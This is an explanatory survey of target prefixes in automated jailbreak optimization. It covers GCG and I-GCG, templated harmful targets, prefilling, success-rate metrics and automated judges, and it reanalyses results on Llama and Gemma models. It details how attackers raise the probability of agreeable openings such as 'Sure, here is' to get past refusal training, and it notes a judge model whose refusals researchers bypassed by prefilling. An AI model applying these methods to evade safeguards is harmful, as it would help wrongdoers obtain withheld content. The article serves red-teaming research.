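# Model-specific and automatically selected target prefixes in jailbreak optimization

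## How optimized jailbreaks use a target prefix

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce content its developers trained it to withhold. People wrote the early ones by hand. In automated attacks, a program optimizes the prompt by changing the text a little at a time and keeping the changes that improve a score. Many of these attacks score a prompt by how likely the model is to begin its answer with a fixed agreeable phrase, such as "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request.

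The *target prefix* is the phrase that the attacker wants the model's response to begin with. The model under attack is the *victim model*, and the text that the attacker optimizes is the *attack prompt*, which can be a suffix added to the request or the whole prompt. Researchers later got very different results by changing only the target prefix.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability of each vocabulary item coming next. A program picks one, appends it and runs the model again. (Always picking the likeliest token is called "greedy decoding".) A refusal is a sequence of tokens that training has made likely after certain requests. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) describes this refusal training as a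 fine-tuning phase that guides a model towards responses people judge safe and towards refusing potentially harmful requests. Deployed products often also filter inputs and outputs. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) classes those filters as system-level defences, whereas the attacks described here aim at the model itself.

The attacker's options depend heavily on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how a slight change in any part of the input would affect the score. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access. With black-box access, the attacker can only send prompts and read replies. Some commercial interfaces have also returned the probabilities of the generated tokens. Andriushchenko and colleagues showed that these are enough for a simple random search that raises the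 probability of the single word "Sure".

### Why a prefix stands in for the answer

An attack succeeds when the victim model gives a full harmful answer, so the natural thing to maximize is the total probability of all such answers. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, write this down as an ideal objective. Let $a$ be the attack prompt and $Y_x$ the set of all answers to request $x$ that count as genuinely harmful. The attacker would like to find

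$$\min_a \; -\log \sum_{y \in Y_x} p(y \mid a).$$

Nobody can compute that sum because there are combinatorially many possible answers to a single request, differing in wording, order, length and detail. A person or program would also have to decide whether each answer belongs in the set.

One option is to pick a single complete answer and maximize its probability. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) considered this in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* and rejected it for two reasons. It targets one answer when many would do, including some the model might be more likely to give. It also ties the attack to one request, and they wanted a suffix that would work for many. Instead, they optimized the suffix only to make the answer begin in the desired way.

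The probability of a prefix is a reasonable proxy for the ideal objective. It equals the summed probability of every complete answer that starts with that prefix, so raising it raises the total probability of those answers. But some of them are harmless, and the objective gives the same credit when the model produces the phrase and then stops, apologizes, or changes the subject. The method therefore relies on an empirical assumption. Zou and colleagues reasoned that if agreeing has become the most likely way to start, the model will probably continue with the content it has just announced. Hand-written jailbreaks had already given this some support, since telling a model to begin with "sure" sometimes worked, although only marginally.

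Repeating the request in the target prefix prevents the suffix from meeting the target by changing the request. Earlier work on models that take images as well as text had found that targeting the first token was often enough. With text alone, however, Zou and colleagues saw that the suffix could cancel the original request and substitute a harmless one, to which the model would readily answer "sure".

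### The loss, token by token

Write the target prefix as tokens $t_1, \dots, t_m$. The loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the prefix, and because a language model assigns probabilities one token at a time, it splits into a sum:

$$L(a) = -\log p(t_1,\dots,t_m \mid a) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(t_j \mid a, t_1,\dots,t_{j-1}).$$

A lower value means the model is more likely to produce the phrase. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes this value as the model's "surprise" at the target. Some researchers divide it by $m$ and report the mean per token, which makes prefixes of different lengths easier to compare.

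Suppose a prefix has three tokens, and under some attack prompt their probabilities are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The whole prefix then has probability 0.36, and the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, is about 1.02.

Each term in the sum conditions on the target's earlier tokens, even where the model would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing and comes from the training of sequence models, where the program feeds in the correct previous token instead of the model's own guess. It allows one pass through the model to score every position at once. It is also exact, because the product of these conditional probabilities is the probability of sampling the phrase.

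The average loss over a target prefix can be a misleading measure of progress. Suppose the first token of a twenty-token prefix has probability 0.02 and the other nineteen each have 0.99. The mean loss is about 0.2, the same as if every token had a probability of roughly 0.81. Greedy decoding would produce the whole prefix if every token were at 0.81, but with the first token at 0.02 it almost certainly wouldn't start the prefix, because it would choose any likelier first token, such as the start of a refusal. The model then doesn't reach the nineteen easy tokens. Restating the request in the prefix adds more of these easy tokens, because the rest of the restatement is fairly predictable once the model has "Sure, here is" and the request in its context.

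The formula is not specific to jailbreaking. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) uses the mean form to make models give a planted answer to a question about a passage. The target is the planted answer, a full stop and the token that ends the model's turn. Because this is the entire output, a sufficiently low loss means that the attack has worked. A jailbreak's target covers only the first few words of a long answer, so the attack can fail despite a low loss, as researchers soon reported.

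### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that Zou and colleagues published in July 2023, made this objective standard. Later papers still use GCG as a baseline, though it is now partly of historical interest.

Tokens are discrete, so text cannot be adjusted in small steps the way a pixel's brightness can. GCG therefore uses gradients only to suggest replacements. At every position in the suffix, the gradient gives a linear estimate of how much the loss would fall if another token stood there. The estimate is crude because swapping a token is not a small change, so the algorithm uses it only to shortlist promising replacements for each position. It then samples single-token swaps at random from the shortlists, runs the victim model on each resulting prompt to get the true loss, keeps the best one and repeats. In the original experiments, the suffix had 20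 tokens, each with a shortlist of 256 replacements, and a run lasted 500 steps, each testing 512 swaps, a tenth of those available.

Most of these components already existed. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, differed from GCG mainly in that it chose one position in advance at each step and tested replacements only there. This difference had a large effect. When the task was to make a model output an exact harmful string, GCG succeeded on 88% of strings with Vicuna-7B and 57% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, two open models of the time, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt. The target in that test was the whole desired output, so the figures measure how well the optimizer works and don't show whether a model that starts with a target prefix will go on to comply.

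Zou and colleagues also summed the loss over several requests and several models, which produced suffixes that worked on commercial systems whose weights they could not access. They counted an attack on a request as successful if any one of a handful of suffixes worked, and reported success rates of 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2.

Defences soon used the target string as well. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a model against a pool of GCG prompts that they kept updating during training. One term of their training loss lowered the probability of GCG's target string, and another raised the probability of a fixed refusal. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the resulting 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 31.8% against Llama-2-7B-Chat. The improvement was smaller against attacks that did not resemble GCG.

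### Prefilling

An attacker who can write the first words of the model's answer can skip the search for a prompt that elicits them. In this technique, called prefilling, the model continues from the attacker's words. With an open-weight model, prefilling requires a small edit to the template that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Some commercial interfaces have offered it as a feature. In 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues combined prefilling with their own prompt on several Claude models and reported success on all 50 of their requests. They warned that the judge model had produced multiple false positives on Claude 2.1.

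An optimized jailbreak with a target prefix has to make the model produce the prefix and then continue with a harmful answer. Prefilling is useful here mostly for measuring the second step, because it supplies the prefix directly, so any remaining failures occur in that step. The *prefilling success rate* is the share of continuations from a prefilled prefix that count as harmful answers to the request. It describes the prefix and the victim model, but does not measure whether any attack prompt could elicit the prefix.

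### Counting successes

Researchers report results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeds. Mazeika and colleagues define it for a single behaviour as the fraction of test prompts whose completions a classifier labels 1 (success) rather than 0, with the victim model decoding greedily. The ASR therefore depends on which person or classifier judges the completions.

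Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt at carrying out the request, and acknowledged that judging this may require a human. Human labelling is slow, so most studies automate it. The crudest automatic method searches the answer for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Mazeika and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR) under this method could shift by up to 30% depending on how many tokens the victim model generated, which earlier papers had not standardized. They fixed the length at 512 tokens and fine-tuned Llama 2 13B as a yes-or-no classifier.

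Another option is to prompt a general-purpose model to grade the answer. Andriushchenko and colleagues had GPT-4 score each answer out of ten and accepted only tens. StrongREJECT, another common judge in this literature, returns a number between 0 and 1, so researchers must choose a cut-off to calculate a success rate. Zhu and colleagues chose 0.6 because it best matched their own hand labels. How well each kind of judge agrees with people is a separate question, which is harder to answer for newer models.

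Judges also differ in purpose. The HarmBench classifier counts a clear attempt at the behaviour as a success even if, for example, the resulting code would not run, because the benchmark was meant to separate a model's safety training from its competence. A researcher who wants to know whether the answer would help a wrongdoer needs a stricter standard.

The requests come mainly from two collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released with GCG, has 500 harmful strings for the exact-output test and a set of harmful instructions. Zou and colleagues count 500 instructions, while Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, count 520. Many papers use only 50 of these instructions, and not always the same 50. HarmBench has 510 behaviours, 110 of which involve images. The other 400 are text: 200 standard requests much like AdvBench's, 100 that ask for copyrighted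 material and 100 that come with a supporting passage of context. The contextual requests respond to a weakness of the older sets, which is that a web search can answer some of their requests. One of the HarmBench researchers spent ten minutes searching the web for each of 20 sampled behaviours and found answers for half of the AdvBench sample but none of the contextual requests.

The same attack on the same model can have very different success rates depending on the experimental setup. For GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zou and colleagues reported 56% when they optimized a separate suffix for each AdvBench behaviour, and 84% on unseen behaviours when they optimized one suffix for 25 behaviours together. Mazeika and colleagues reported 31.8% on HarmBench. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a single suffix on 20 HarmBench behaviours, tested it on 200 and reported 43.7%.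 All three studies used an affirmative opening as the target. Target prefixes are therefore best compared within a single study that uses the same requests, judge and optimizer for each.

### The agreeable prefix in 2026

The agreeable prefix is still in ordinary use three years later. In October 2026, Wu and colleagues claimed that existing optimization-based attacks all share one objective, a token-level stand-in for compliance such as the likelihood of "Sure, here is". This is a broad characterization rather than the result of a survey, and it covers several methods that alter the prefix or add terms to the objective. Wu and colleagues had a reason to group these methods together, since they were introducing an attack that scores the victim model's full reply instead.

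Individual papers show that the old target is still in use. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a prompt-injection benchmark from the same month, covers attacks that hide instructions in files and web pages that an AI agent will read. It used GCG suffixes generated against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the target was one fixed sentence that promises help right away without restating the request. *TERM* (2026) proposes a defence and tests it against seven kinds of attack, including GCG. A defence's success against plain GCG is evidence about only one objective and one opening phrase.

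In September 2026, Xiao and colleagues kept the predefined affirmative prefix and worked on the search instead. They observed that the prefix loss stays above zero even for a request the attack has already broken, because the model never assigns the exact wording a probability of 1. An optimizer that averages over many requests therefore keeps reducing the loss on easy requests instead of concentrating on the hard ones. To fix this, they ran many short searches, gave extra weight to the requests with the highest loss, and continued only the promising suffixes. With GCG's target unchanged, the success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 43.7% to 78.7%, averaged over three random seeds. On this fairly old model, at least, much of the shortfall came from the search, so a poor result with the standard prefix does not by itself show that the prefix is at fault.

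## First doubts about the fixed prefix, and templated targets

GCG tests hundreds of suffixes at every step, and at the end of a run the attacker keeps the one with the lowest loss. In 2024, two groups found that this suffix was often not the one most likely to work, which raised doubts about the target prefix as well as the search.

### Low loss without a jailbreak

In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) began with one randomly chosen AdvBench request and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They plotted the loss of the candidate suffixes throughout the run and marked the ones that jailbroke the model. Suffixes with a lower loss were more likely to work, but some failed, and at every step many suffixes with a higher loss succeeded.

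They then ran GCG on 30 requests. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, trying only the lowest-loss suffix broke 20% of the requests. When they instead tried every suffix GCG had sampled, and counted a request as broken if any of them worked, the figure rose to 77%. On Vicuna-7B, it rose from 93% to 100%.

Much of that rise could come from more attempts, since 1,000 steps with 256 candidates each allow up to 256,000 tries per request. The number of successes per request is more informative. On the 23 Llama-2 requests where at least one suffix worked, an average of about 12,300 distinct suffixes did, or roughly one in twenty. The lowest-loss suffix worked on 6 of the 23, or about one in four. By this rough calculation, choosing by loss was around five times better than choosing at random, but it still failed on most of the requests for which GCG had found a working suffix.

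But poor selection doesn't explain every failure. Liao and Sun applied the same procedure to 445 requests to collect training data for a model that writes suffixes. For 127 of the requests, none of the suffixes GCG sampled worked against Llama-2-7B-Chat.

In *Don't Say No*, Zhou and Wang (2024) looked for the same mismatch in suffixes meant to work on many requests, where each suffix has its own attack success rate (ASR). They ran GCG for 500 steps, sampled 50 suffixes every 25 steps, and compared each suffix's loss with its ASR. The suffix with the lowest loss did not have the highest ASR.

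### The first-token problem

To find out why low-loss suffixes failed, Liao and Sun collected failed suffixes that had the lowest loss at some point in a run on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They fed the model the target prefix one token at a time and recorded how highly it ranked each correct next token. From the second token onwards, the correct token ranked at or near the top. The first token ranked far lower, because the model was still more likely to open with an apology or a similar phrase. When it did, the rest of the answer was usually a refusal too.

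An average that hides one very unlikely token can also make GCG prefer the wrong suffix. Here are invented numbers for two attack prompts with the same 20-token target prefix:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first token | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Probability of each later token | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Total loss | 4.80 | 4.84 |
| Mean loss per token | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Result of greedy decoding | almost certainly a different opening | the whole target prefix |

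GCG would keep prompt A because its loss is slightly lower, even though the model starts as wanted only 1% of the time when sampling. The loss correctly measures how likely the exact prefix is, and both prompts produce that prefix a little less than 1% of the time. But under prompt A the model usually begins some other answer, most likely a refusal, whereas under prompt B it starts agreeing more than half the time and then usually words the rest differently, which may suit the attacker just as well.

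Liao and Sun link this to *exposure bias*, a known drawback of teacher forcing in which the model isn't trained to continue from its own mistakes. The jailbreak loss has a similar flaw, because the scores for tokens 2 to 20 mean little if the model is about to write "Sorry".

An obvious remedy is to give the early tokens more weight. Liao and Sun tried this and found that it did not get rid of the failures. Zhou and Wang, who call the problem "token shift", proposed a gentle weighting for token $i$ of a prefix with $H$ tokens:

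$$w_i = 0.5 + 0.5\cos\!\left(\frac{i}{H}\cdot\frac{\pi}{2}\right).$$

The weight falls from about 1 at the first token to 0.5 at the last. The printed formula multiplies each token's probability by its weight, which cannot have the intended effect. Taking the logarithm turns the weights into an added constant that is the same for every suffix, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The weights have to multiply the log-probabilities instead, which is presumably what Zhou and Wang meant. With that correction, prompt B's loss in the table above falls to 3.97 and prompt A's only to 4.75, so GCG would now keep prompt B.

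Zhou and Wang report that, with their full loss, the lowest-loss suffix in the final batch also had the highest ASR. That loss includes a second term that penalizes refusal phrases, so the result doesn't show the effect of the weighting alone. It may still be compatible with Liao and Sun's failure to fix the problem. Weighting can change which of two available suffixes GCG selects, but it can't supply a suffix that makes the first token likely. In the example, the first token already accounts for 96% of prompt A's loss, so making that token more likely is the main way to reduce the loss. If the optimizer hasn't done so, probably none of the swaps it tried helped.

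### Agreeing and then changing the subject

Andriushchenko and colleagues avoided the averaging problem because their random search raised the probability of a single token, "Sure". They still found that a good score could come with a useless answer. With very long suffixes (around 60 tokens), the model often began with "Sure" and then answered an unrelated request.

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared suffix lengths on Gemma-7B, with 1,000 search iterations for each. The best length was about 25 tokens. The 60-token suffixes had clearly the lowest ASR, but not the lowest average probability of "Sure". Longer suffixes also tended to reach worse scores, even though they gave the search more tokens to adjust, so part of the drop in ASR was an ordinary search failure. The researchers treat the plot of these results as only partial confirmation of the drift they had seen when reading answers.

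The drift resembles the problem that led Zou and colleagues to restate the request in GCG's target. A suffix can make the model respond to something other than the request, and a one-word target does not penalize this. Andriushchenko and colleagues included the request and the full agreeable phrase in their handwritten prompt, but this did not always prevent drift when the suffix was long enough.

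### Evidence that the loss is still useful

A year later, in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) got good results with an attack that depends on the prefix loss. One language model writes readable attack prompts, and the program ranks them by how likely each makes the usual agreeable phrase. A second model compares the ranked prompts and explains why the better ones might have scored better, and a third turns the explanation into new instructions for the first. The standard run has 15 rounds of 16 prompts.

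They tested the attack on 50 HarmBench requests and checked every claimed jailbreak by hand. One of the models they attacked was Llama-3-8B-RR, a version of Llama-3-8B further trained to resist jailbreaks. On average, successful attempts started and ended with a lower loss than failed ones. The attack succeeded on 44% of the requests on this model, compared with 2% for GCG.

The loss on Llama-3-8B-RR stayed high even when the attack worked, and the successful answers did not begin with the target prefix. Some began with a refusal and then complied. The loss was therefore useful for comparing prompts, even though the model almost never produced that prefix.

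The gap in average loss could partly reflect differences between requests, since the successful attempts already had a lower loss at the start and some requests may have been easier. A second experiment avoids this problem. The ASR fell when Sabbaghi and colleagues gave the feedback model the prompts in reverse order, with the worst presented as the best, so the original order must have carried some useful information.

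All of this is consistent with the 2024 findings. If 10% of 1,000 low-loss prompts work and 1% of 1,000 high-loss prompts work, then 100 of the 110 successes have a low loss, and the successes' average loss is well below that of the failures. An attacker who picks one low-loss prompt will still fail nine times in ten. Liao and Sun had seen the same general tendency in their own plot, but they objected to relying on the single lowest loss. This is especially risky in a GCG run, which ends with many similar suffixes whose losses differ only slightly. Sabbaghi and colleagues compared prompts that differed much more, and their method needed only a rough ordering.

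Sabbaghi and colleagues hit the same limit when they moved prompts to models whose probabilities they could not see. They optimized prompts against Llama-2-7B and tried them on GPT-4o. The attack succeeded on 34% of requests when they sent one prompt per request, chosen because it had jailbroken Llama-2-7B or had the lowest loss on it, and on 94% when they sent every prompt from the run. As in the AmpleGCG experiment, some of that gain comes from the extra attempts. They call the loss only a heuristic in this setting.

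### I-GCG and the templated target

In May 2024, Jia, Pang and colleagues made the first prominent attempt to change the words of the target. Their paper, *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, proposed an attack called I-GCG. They were concerned that a model can begin its answer exactly as the attacker wants and then refuse. They thought a suffix optimized only for "Sure, here is" and the request doesn't carry enough information to jailbreak the model.

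Their solution was a *templated target*. It keeps "Sure" at the start and "here is" plus the restated request at the end, and adds a short clause between them describing the model's output as harmful. They used the same handwritten clause for every request. The loss is the same but now covers the longer text.

Jia and colleagues say the clause misleads the model, but they don't test how. Plausibly, refusing becomes less natural once the model has called its answer harmful and carried on. If so, a suffix that makes the model write the clause also makes it more likely to continue past the prefix. But the clause doesn't address the first-token problem, because the first token is still "Sure" and a longer target adds more easy tokens to the average.

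Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the new target makes optimization harder and the attack slower. The suffix has to make a longer and stranger sentence likely. They changed the search in two ways to compensate.

The first change lets GCG replace several tokens in one step. GCG keeps only the best single-token swap, while I-GCG takes the seven best and tries the best one alone, then the best two together, and so on up to all seven. It keeps the combination with the lowest loss, so the number of replaced tokens varies from step to step. On one randomly chosen request, GCG converged in about 400 steps with this change, compared with about 2,000 without it.

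The second change is to the search's starting point. I-GCG first finds a suffix for an easy request, which Jia and colleagues drew from the fraud category, and then starts the search for every other request from that suffix. They call this easy-to-hard initialization. Andriushchenko and colleagues had independently used the same idea with random search, calling it "self-transfer".

### The 100% result

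Jia and colleagues tested I-GCG on 50 AdvBench requests and four open models, and reported an ASR of 100% on every model. Their GCG baseline had already reached 98% on Vicuna-7B-1.5, 98% on Guanaco-7B and 92% on Mistral-7B-Instruct-0.2, so only Llama-2-7B-Chat, where GCG reached 54%, left much room for improvement.

They checked the answers in three stages. A program first rejected answers containing any phrase from a list of typical refusals. ChatGPT-3.5 then judged whether each remaining answer was a clear and substantial instance of the requested behaviour. Finally, they manually reviewed the answers that had passed. This was stricter than the keyword matching common at the time. No stage could restore an answer rejected earlier, so a harmful answer that happened to contain a word on the list, such as "illegal", counted as a failure.

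An automated judge might still be biased and rate an answer that calls itself harmful as more harmful than the same content without the label. The manual review should have caught the worst cases, but the paper doesn't say how many people did it or whether they knew which method had produced each answer.

I-GCG also scored 100% on a competition benchmark, the NeurIPS 2023 Red Teaming Track. The three baseline methods, which did not include GCG, scored 0.2% or less. For this test, Jia and colleagues used a longer template that added an evil persona, so the target was not quite the same.

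I-GCG's suffixes were still largely specific to the model they were optimized on. Those optimized on Vicuna-7B-1.5 jailbroke ChatGPT-3.5 on 22% of requests and ChatGPT-4 on 4%, compared with 10% and 0% for GCG.

### How much the template contributes

I-GCG changes three things at once, so we can't tell from the 100% figure which of them mattered. Jia and colleagues tested the components separately in an ablation on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The request counts below are calculated from their percentages.

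| Change to GCG | ASR | Requests broken, of 50 | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 27 | 510 |
| Templated target only | 82% | 41 | 955 |
| Multi-token updates only | 72% | 36 | 418 |
| Easy-to-hard initialization only | 68% | 34 | 64 |
| All three | 100% | 50 | 55 |

The template had the largest effect of any single change. It succeeded on 14 more of the 50 requests than plain GCG, too many to attribute to chance. Its lead over multi-token updates was only five requests, so the ranking of the three changes is much less certain.

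The average iteration count nearly doubled, which confirms that the templated target was harder to reach. The better ASR is good evidence for the template if plain GCG was allowed to search for just as long; otherwise, some of the gain may come from the longer search. Xiao and colleagues' later gains with an unchanged target showed that the search alone can matter a great deal on this model.

The more serious gap is that no run combines multi-token updates with easy-to-hard initialization and leaves out the template, so the table doesn't show whether the full attack needs the template at all. If each change removes a fixed share of the remaining failures, the two search changes together would reach roughly 80% success, and all three about 92%. The real figure for all three was higher, so the changes may well reinforce one another, and the 80% estimate could also be too low.

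Results from Andriushchenko and colleagues show why the missing row matters. Their handwritten prompt combined with random search succeeded on 50% of requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and adding self-transfer raised that to 100%. The target was the single word "Sure" in both cases. Their attack differed from I-GCG in its prompt, search method and judge, so these results can't fill in the missing row, but they do show that a better starting point can close the whole gap on this model without any harmful self-description in the target.

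Jia and colleagues also tried five other wordings of the clause, each describing the model's answer or behaviour as risky, unsafe or dangerous, and all five scored 100% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They took this as support for harmful self-description in general. But the original template had reached only 82% by itself, so these runs almost certainly included the other two changes. Because every wording got the maximum score, the test can't distinguish a good clause from a poor one. If the search improvements were enough for the attack to succeed on all 50 requests, an unrelated clause might also have scored 100%.

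A neutral clause of the same length would have been a useful control. If it had worked as well as the harmful clause with plain GCG, the benefit would have come from something other than the meaning of the words, such as the extra length or the longer search. The 82% figure is good evidence that changing the target can help on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but without that control it is only weak evidence about why the change helps.

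Jia and colleagues name better design of the clause as one of the things left to explore. They chose their wordings by hand and used the same ones for every request. Zhu and colleagues later used a program to choose the prefix for each model and request.

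## Why the standard prefix failed on newer models

The early doubts about "Sure, here is" came mostly from results on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where low-loss suffixes often failed because the model never started writing the prefix. In a December 2024 paper, later presented at NeurIPS 2025, Zhu and colleagues reported a different failure in models released in 2024. These models often wrote the prefix, but then stopped, took it back or wrote something useless.

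### Eight hundred responses

Zhu and colleagues ran GCG with its usual target on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT, using 50 requests from AdvBench. Newer models are often more lenient about topics such as misinformation than about topics such as self-harm, so results depend on the mix of requests. To reduce this variation, the researchers chose only highly harmful requests, though they left out a few sensitive topics such as child abuse. They labelled all 800 responses by hand.

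To count as a success, a response had to agree to the request, answer it completely, and be faithful to it, meaning on-topic, detailed and realistic. All other responses fell into three classes. A *direct refusal* declines from the start. An *incomplete response* gives the target prefix, then either ends or adds a disclaimer that refuses the request. An *unfaithful response* looks cooperative and can run to hundreds of words, but doesn't fulfill the request. In one example, the model moved the request into the plot of a video game. In another, it took the verb "plant" to mean gardening and gave advice about seeds and watering.

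GCG failed on roughly 90% of attempts against each model, but in very different ways. The breakdown below is for 20-token suffixes and comes from Zhu and colleagues' automated judge, so it may not match their hand labels exactly.

| Victim model | Success | Direct refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13.0% | 72.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.8% | 45.6% | 22.1% | 19.5% |
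| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16.8% | 48.3% | 16.8% | 18.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 11.2% | 4.0% | 17.0% | 67.8% |

Llama-2 mostly refused outright and never gave an incomplete response. Gemma-2 almost never refused outright, and about two thirds of its responses were unfaithful. The two Llama-3 models were in between. Zhu and colleagues say newer models have shifted from refusing to correcting themselves partway through, and they suspect this comes from safety training. Model age accounts for only part of the pattern, since Llama-3.1 refused slightly more often than Llama-3, and the extreme case, Gemma-2, comes from a different developer.

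The Llama-2 figure is much lower than the 54% and 56% that Jia et al. and Zou et al. reported for GCG on the same model. A stricter definition of success can't explain most of the gap. Nearly three quarters of the responses were plain refusals, so the rate would have been only about 28% even if every unfaithful response had counted as a success. The rest must come from other differences in the experiments, and the deliberately harsh choice of requests is one likely cause.

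### Meeting the target without a harmful answer

A little algebra separates the two steps of an attack, producing the target prefix and then continuing with a harmful answer. For an attack prompt $a$ and a target prefix $t$,

$$P(\text{success}\mid a) = p(t\mid a)\,q(a) + r(a).$$

Here $p(t\mid a)$ is the probability that the answer begins with the prefix, $q(a)$ is the probability that an answer with this beginning is a complete harmful answer, and $r(a)$ is the probability of a harmful answer that begins some other way. GCG's loss is $-\log p(t\mid a)$, so increasing $q$ or $r$ does not lower it.

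Suppose $q$ is 0.15 and $r$ is negligible. Raising the probability of the prefix from 0.4 to 1 then raises the success rate from 6% to 15%. The loss is now zero, so the optimizer can't improve the attack further, although it still fails 85% of the time. Zhu and colleagues call such an objective *misspecified* because an attack can fully meet it without producing the intended harmful answer.

In the first of two tests for misspecification, they grouped the GCG responses by the attack's final loss. At lower losses, direct refusals became less common, but incomplete and unfaithful responses became more common, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%. This problem is separate from the unlikely first token that Liao and Sun found, because here the model does produce the prefix.

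That comparison doesn't directly show what happens when a better search lowers the loss for the same request, because attacks that end at a low loss may involve different requests or models from those that end at a high loss. In an experiment that comes closer to testing this, they kept the standard prefix but doubled the suffix from 20 tokens to 40, which generally lowered the final loss. The success rate changed little on the three newer models: from 12.8% to 16.4% on Llama-3, 16.8% to 16.5% on Llama-3.1, and 11.2% to 9.5% on Gemma-2. On Llama-2 it doubled, from 13.0% to 26.1%, as direct refusals fell from 72.3% to 49.7%.

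So the search was still a large part of the problem on Llama-2, which fits with the gains Xiao and colleagues later got on that model from a better search. A better search could fix little on Gemma-2, because only 4% of the responses were direct refusals.

The other test removed the optimizer. Zhu and colleagues prefilled each model's answer with "Sure, here is" and the restated request, then let the model write the rest. Direct refusals disappeared because the answer already started by agreeing. But the success rate was not much higher than with GCG, because many of the continuations were still incomplete or unfaithful. In the notation above, prefilling measures $q$ without $p$, so these results mean that $q$ was low.

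This is the stronger of the two tests, but it doesn't establish $q$ for every attack prompt. The prompt stays in context as the model writes the rest of its answer, so a different prompt can change the continuation.

On Llama-3.1, the standard prefix succeeded 47.0% of the time when Zhu and colleagues let GCG write the whole 40-token attack prompt, up from about 17% when GCG only added a suffix to the request. They suggest that opening the prompt with the harmful request may make the model more likely to refuse. The same change did little for Llama-3 (14.1%) and nothing for Gemma-2 (7.4%), where incomplete and unfaithful responses offset most of the gain from fewer refusals. The standard prefix was therefore a poor target on all three newer models when GCG could only add a suffix, but on Llama-3.1 much of the difficulty depended on the rest of the prompt.

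### A phrase the model rarely uses

Zhu and colleagues also argue that the standard objective is *overconstrained* because it requires one exact wording when many others would serve just as well. This makes $p(t\mid a)$ needlessly hard to raise, and an awkward target makes the already difficult search harder still. The objective also excludes harmful answers with other wordings that would count towards $r$.

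Llama-3, for example, rarely begins an answer with "Sure" but often begins with "Here". Changing the target's opening from "Sure, here is" to "Here is", with the restated request unchanged, gave consistently lower final losses when GCG was run again.

In the main text, Zhu and colleagues say that the new prefixes consistently led to higher success rates, but in the caption to the plot of these runs, they say that the rates stayed the same or improved slightly. The caption is the safer reading. It supports the conclusion that making the prefix easier to produce brought little or no gain in harmful answers, even though the standard wording was "overconstrained", meaning that it was harder for Llama-3 to produce than a near-synonym.

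The two problems together could explain this result. If GCG makes the model write "Here is" more often, but the model still tends to stop or go off topic after restating the request, the extra agreement produces incomplete or unfaithful responses. The experiment can't confirm this, because changing the opening word might also change how the model continues. It does show why a target that is easy to reach isn't necessarily a good one.

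### Judges that mistake agreement for success

Incomplete and unfaithful responses are also hard for automated judges to classify. Zhu and colleagues compared their own labels for the 800 responses with the verdicts of three existing judges: the HarmBench classifier, a version of StrongREJECT fine-tuned from Gemma-2B, and Llama-3-70B with the instructions from JailbreakBench, another jailbreak benchmark. They chose StrongREJECT's cut-off to fit these same labels, so its result may be slightly inflated.

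They then built their own judge by prompting Llama-3.1-70B to prioritize completeness and faithfulness. The model has to reason before giving a verdict. It sometimes refused to assess sensitive material, so they prefilled its answer with an agreeable phrase, as attackers do with victim models.

| Agreement with human labels | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Llama-3.1 | Gemma-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
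| HarmBench | 93.5% | 84.5% | 92.5% | 76.0% | 86.6% |
| JailbreakBench | 93.0% | 84.0% | 88.0% | 77.0% | 85.5% |
| StrongREJECT | 94.5% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 82.5% | 89.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues' judge | 94.0% | 93.0% | 94.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% |

All four judges were accurate on Llama-2, whose responses were mostly plain refusals. None of the existing judges labeled a direct refusal as a success. Their false positives came from incomplete and unfaithful responses, which is why they were least accurate on Gemma-2. GCG succeeded on about 10% of attempts against Gemma-2 according to the human labels, but the existing judges' estimates were as high as nearly 40%.

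StrongREJECT did better than HarmBench and JailbreakBench on responses that stopped after the prefix. It scored one of these 0.13, while the other two counted it as harmful. All three wrongly rated the gardening answer as harmful, and StrongREJECT scored it 0.93.

The agreement rates are less reassuring than they look, because a high rate means little when successes are rare. If only 10% of the attacks on Gemma-2 succeeded, a program that called every response a failure would agree with the labels about 90% of the time, more often than any judge in the table, but would be useless for comparing attacks. The new judge's lead also calls for some caution, since the same team set the labelling standard and wrote the judge's instructions. Its average advantage over StrongREJECT was only 2.5 percentage points.

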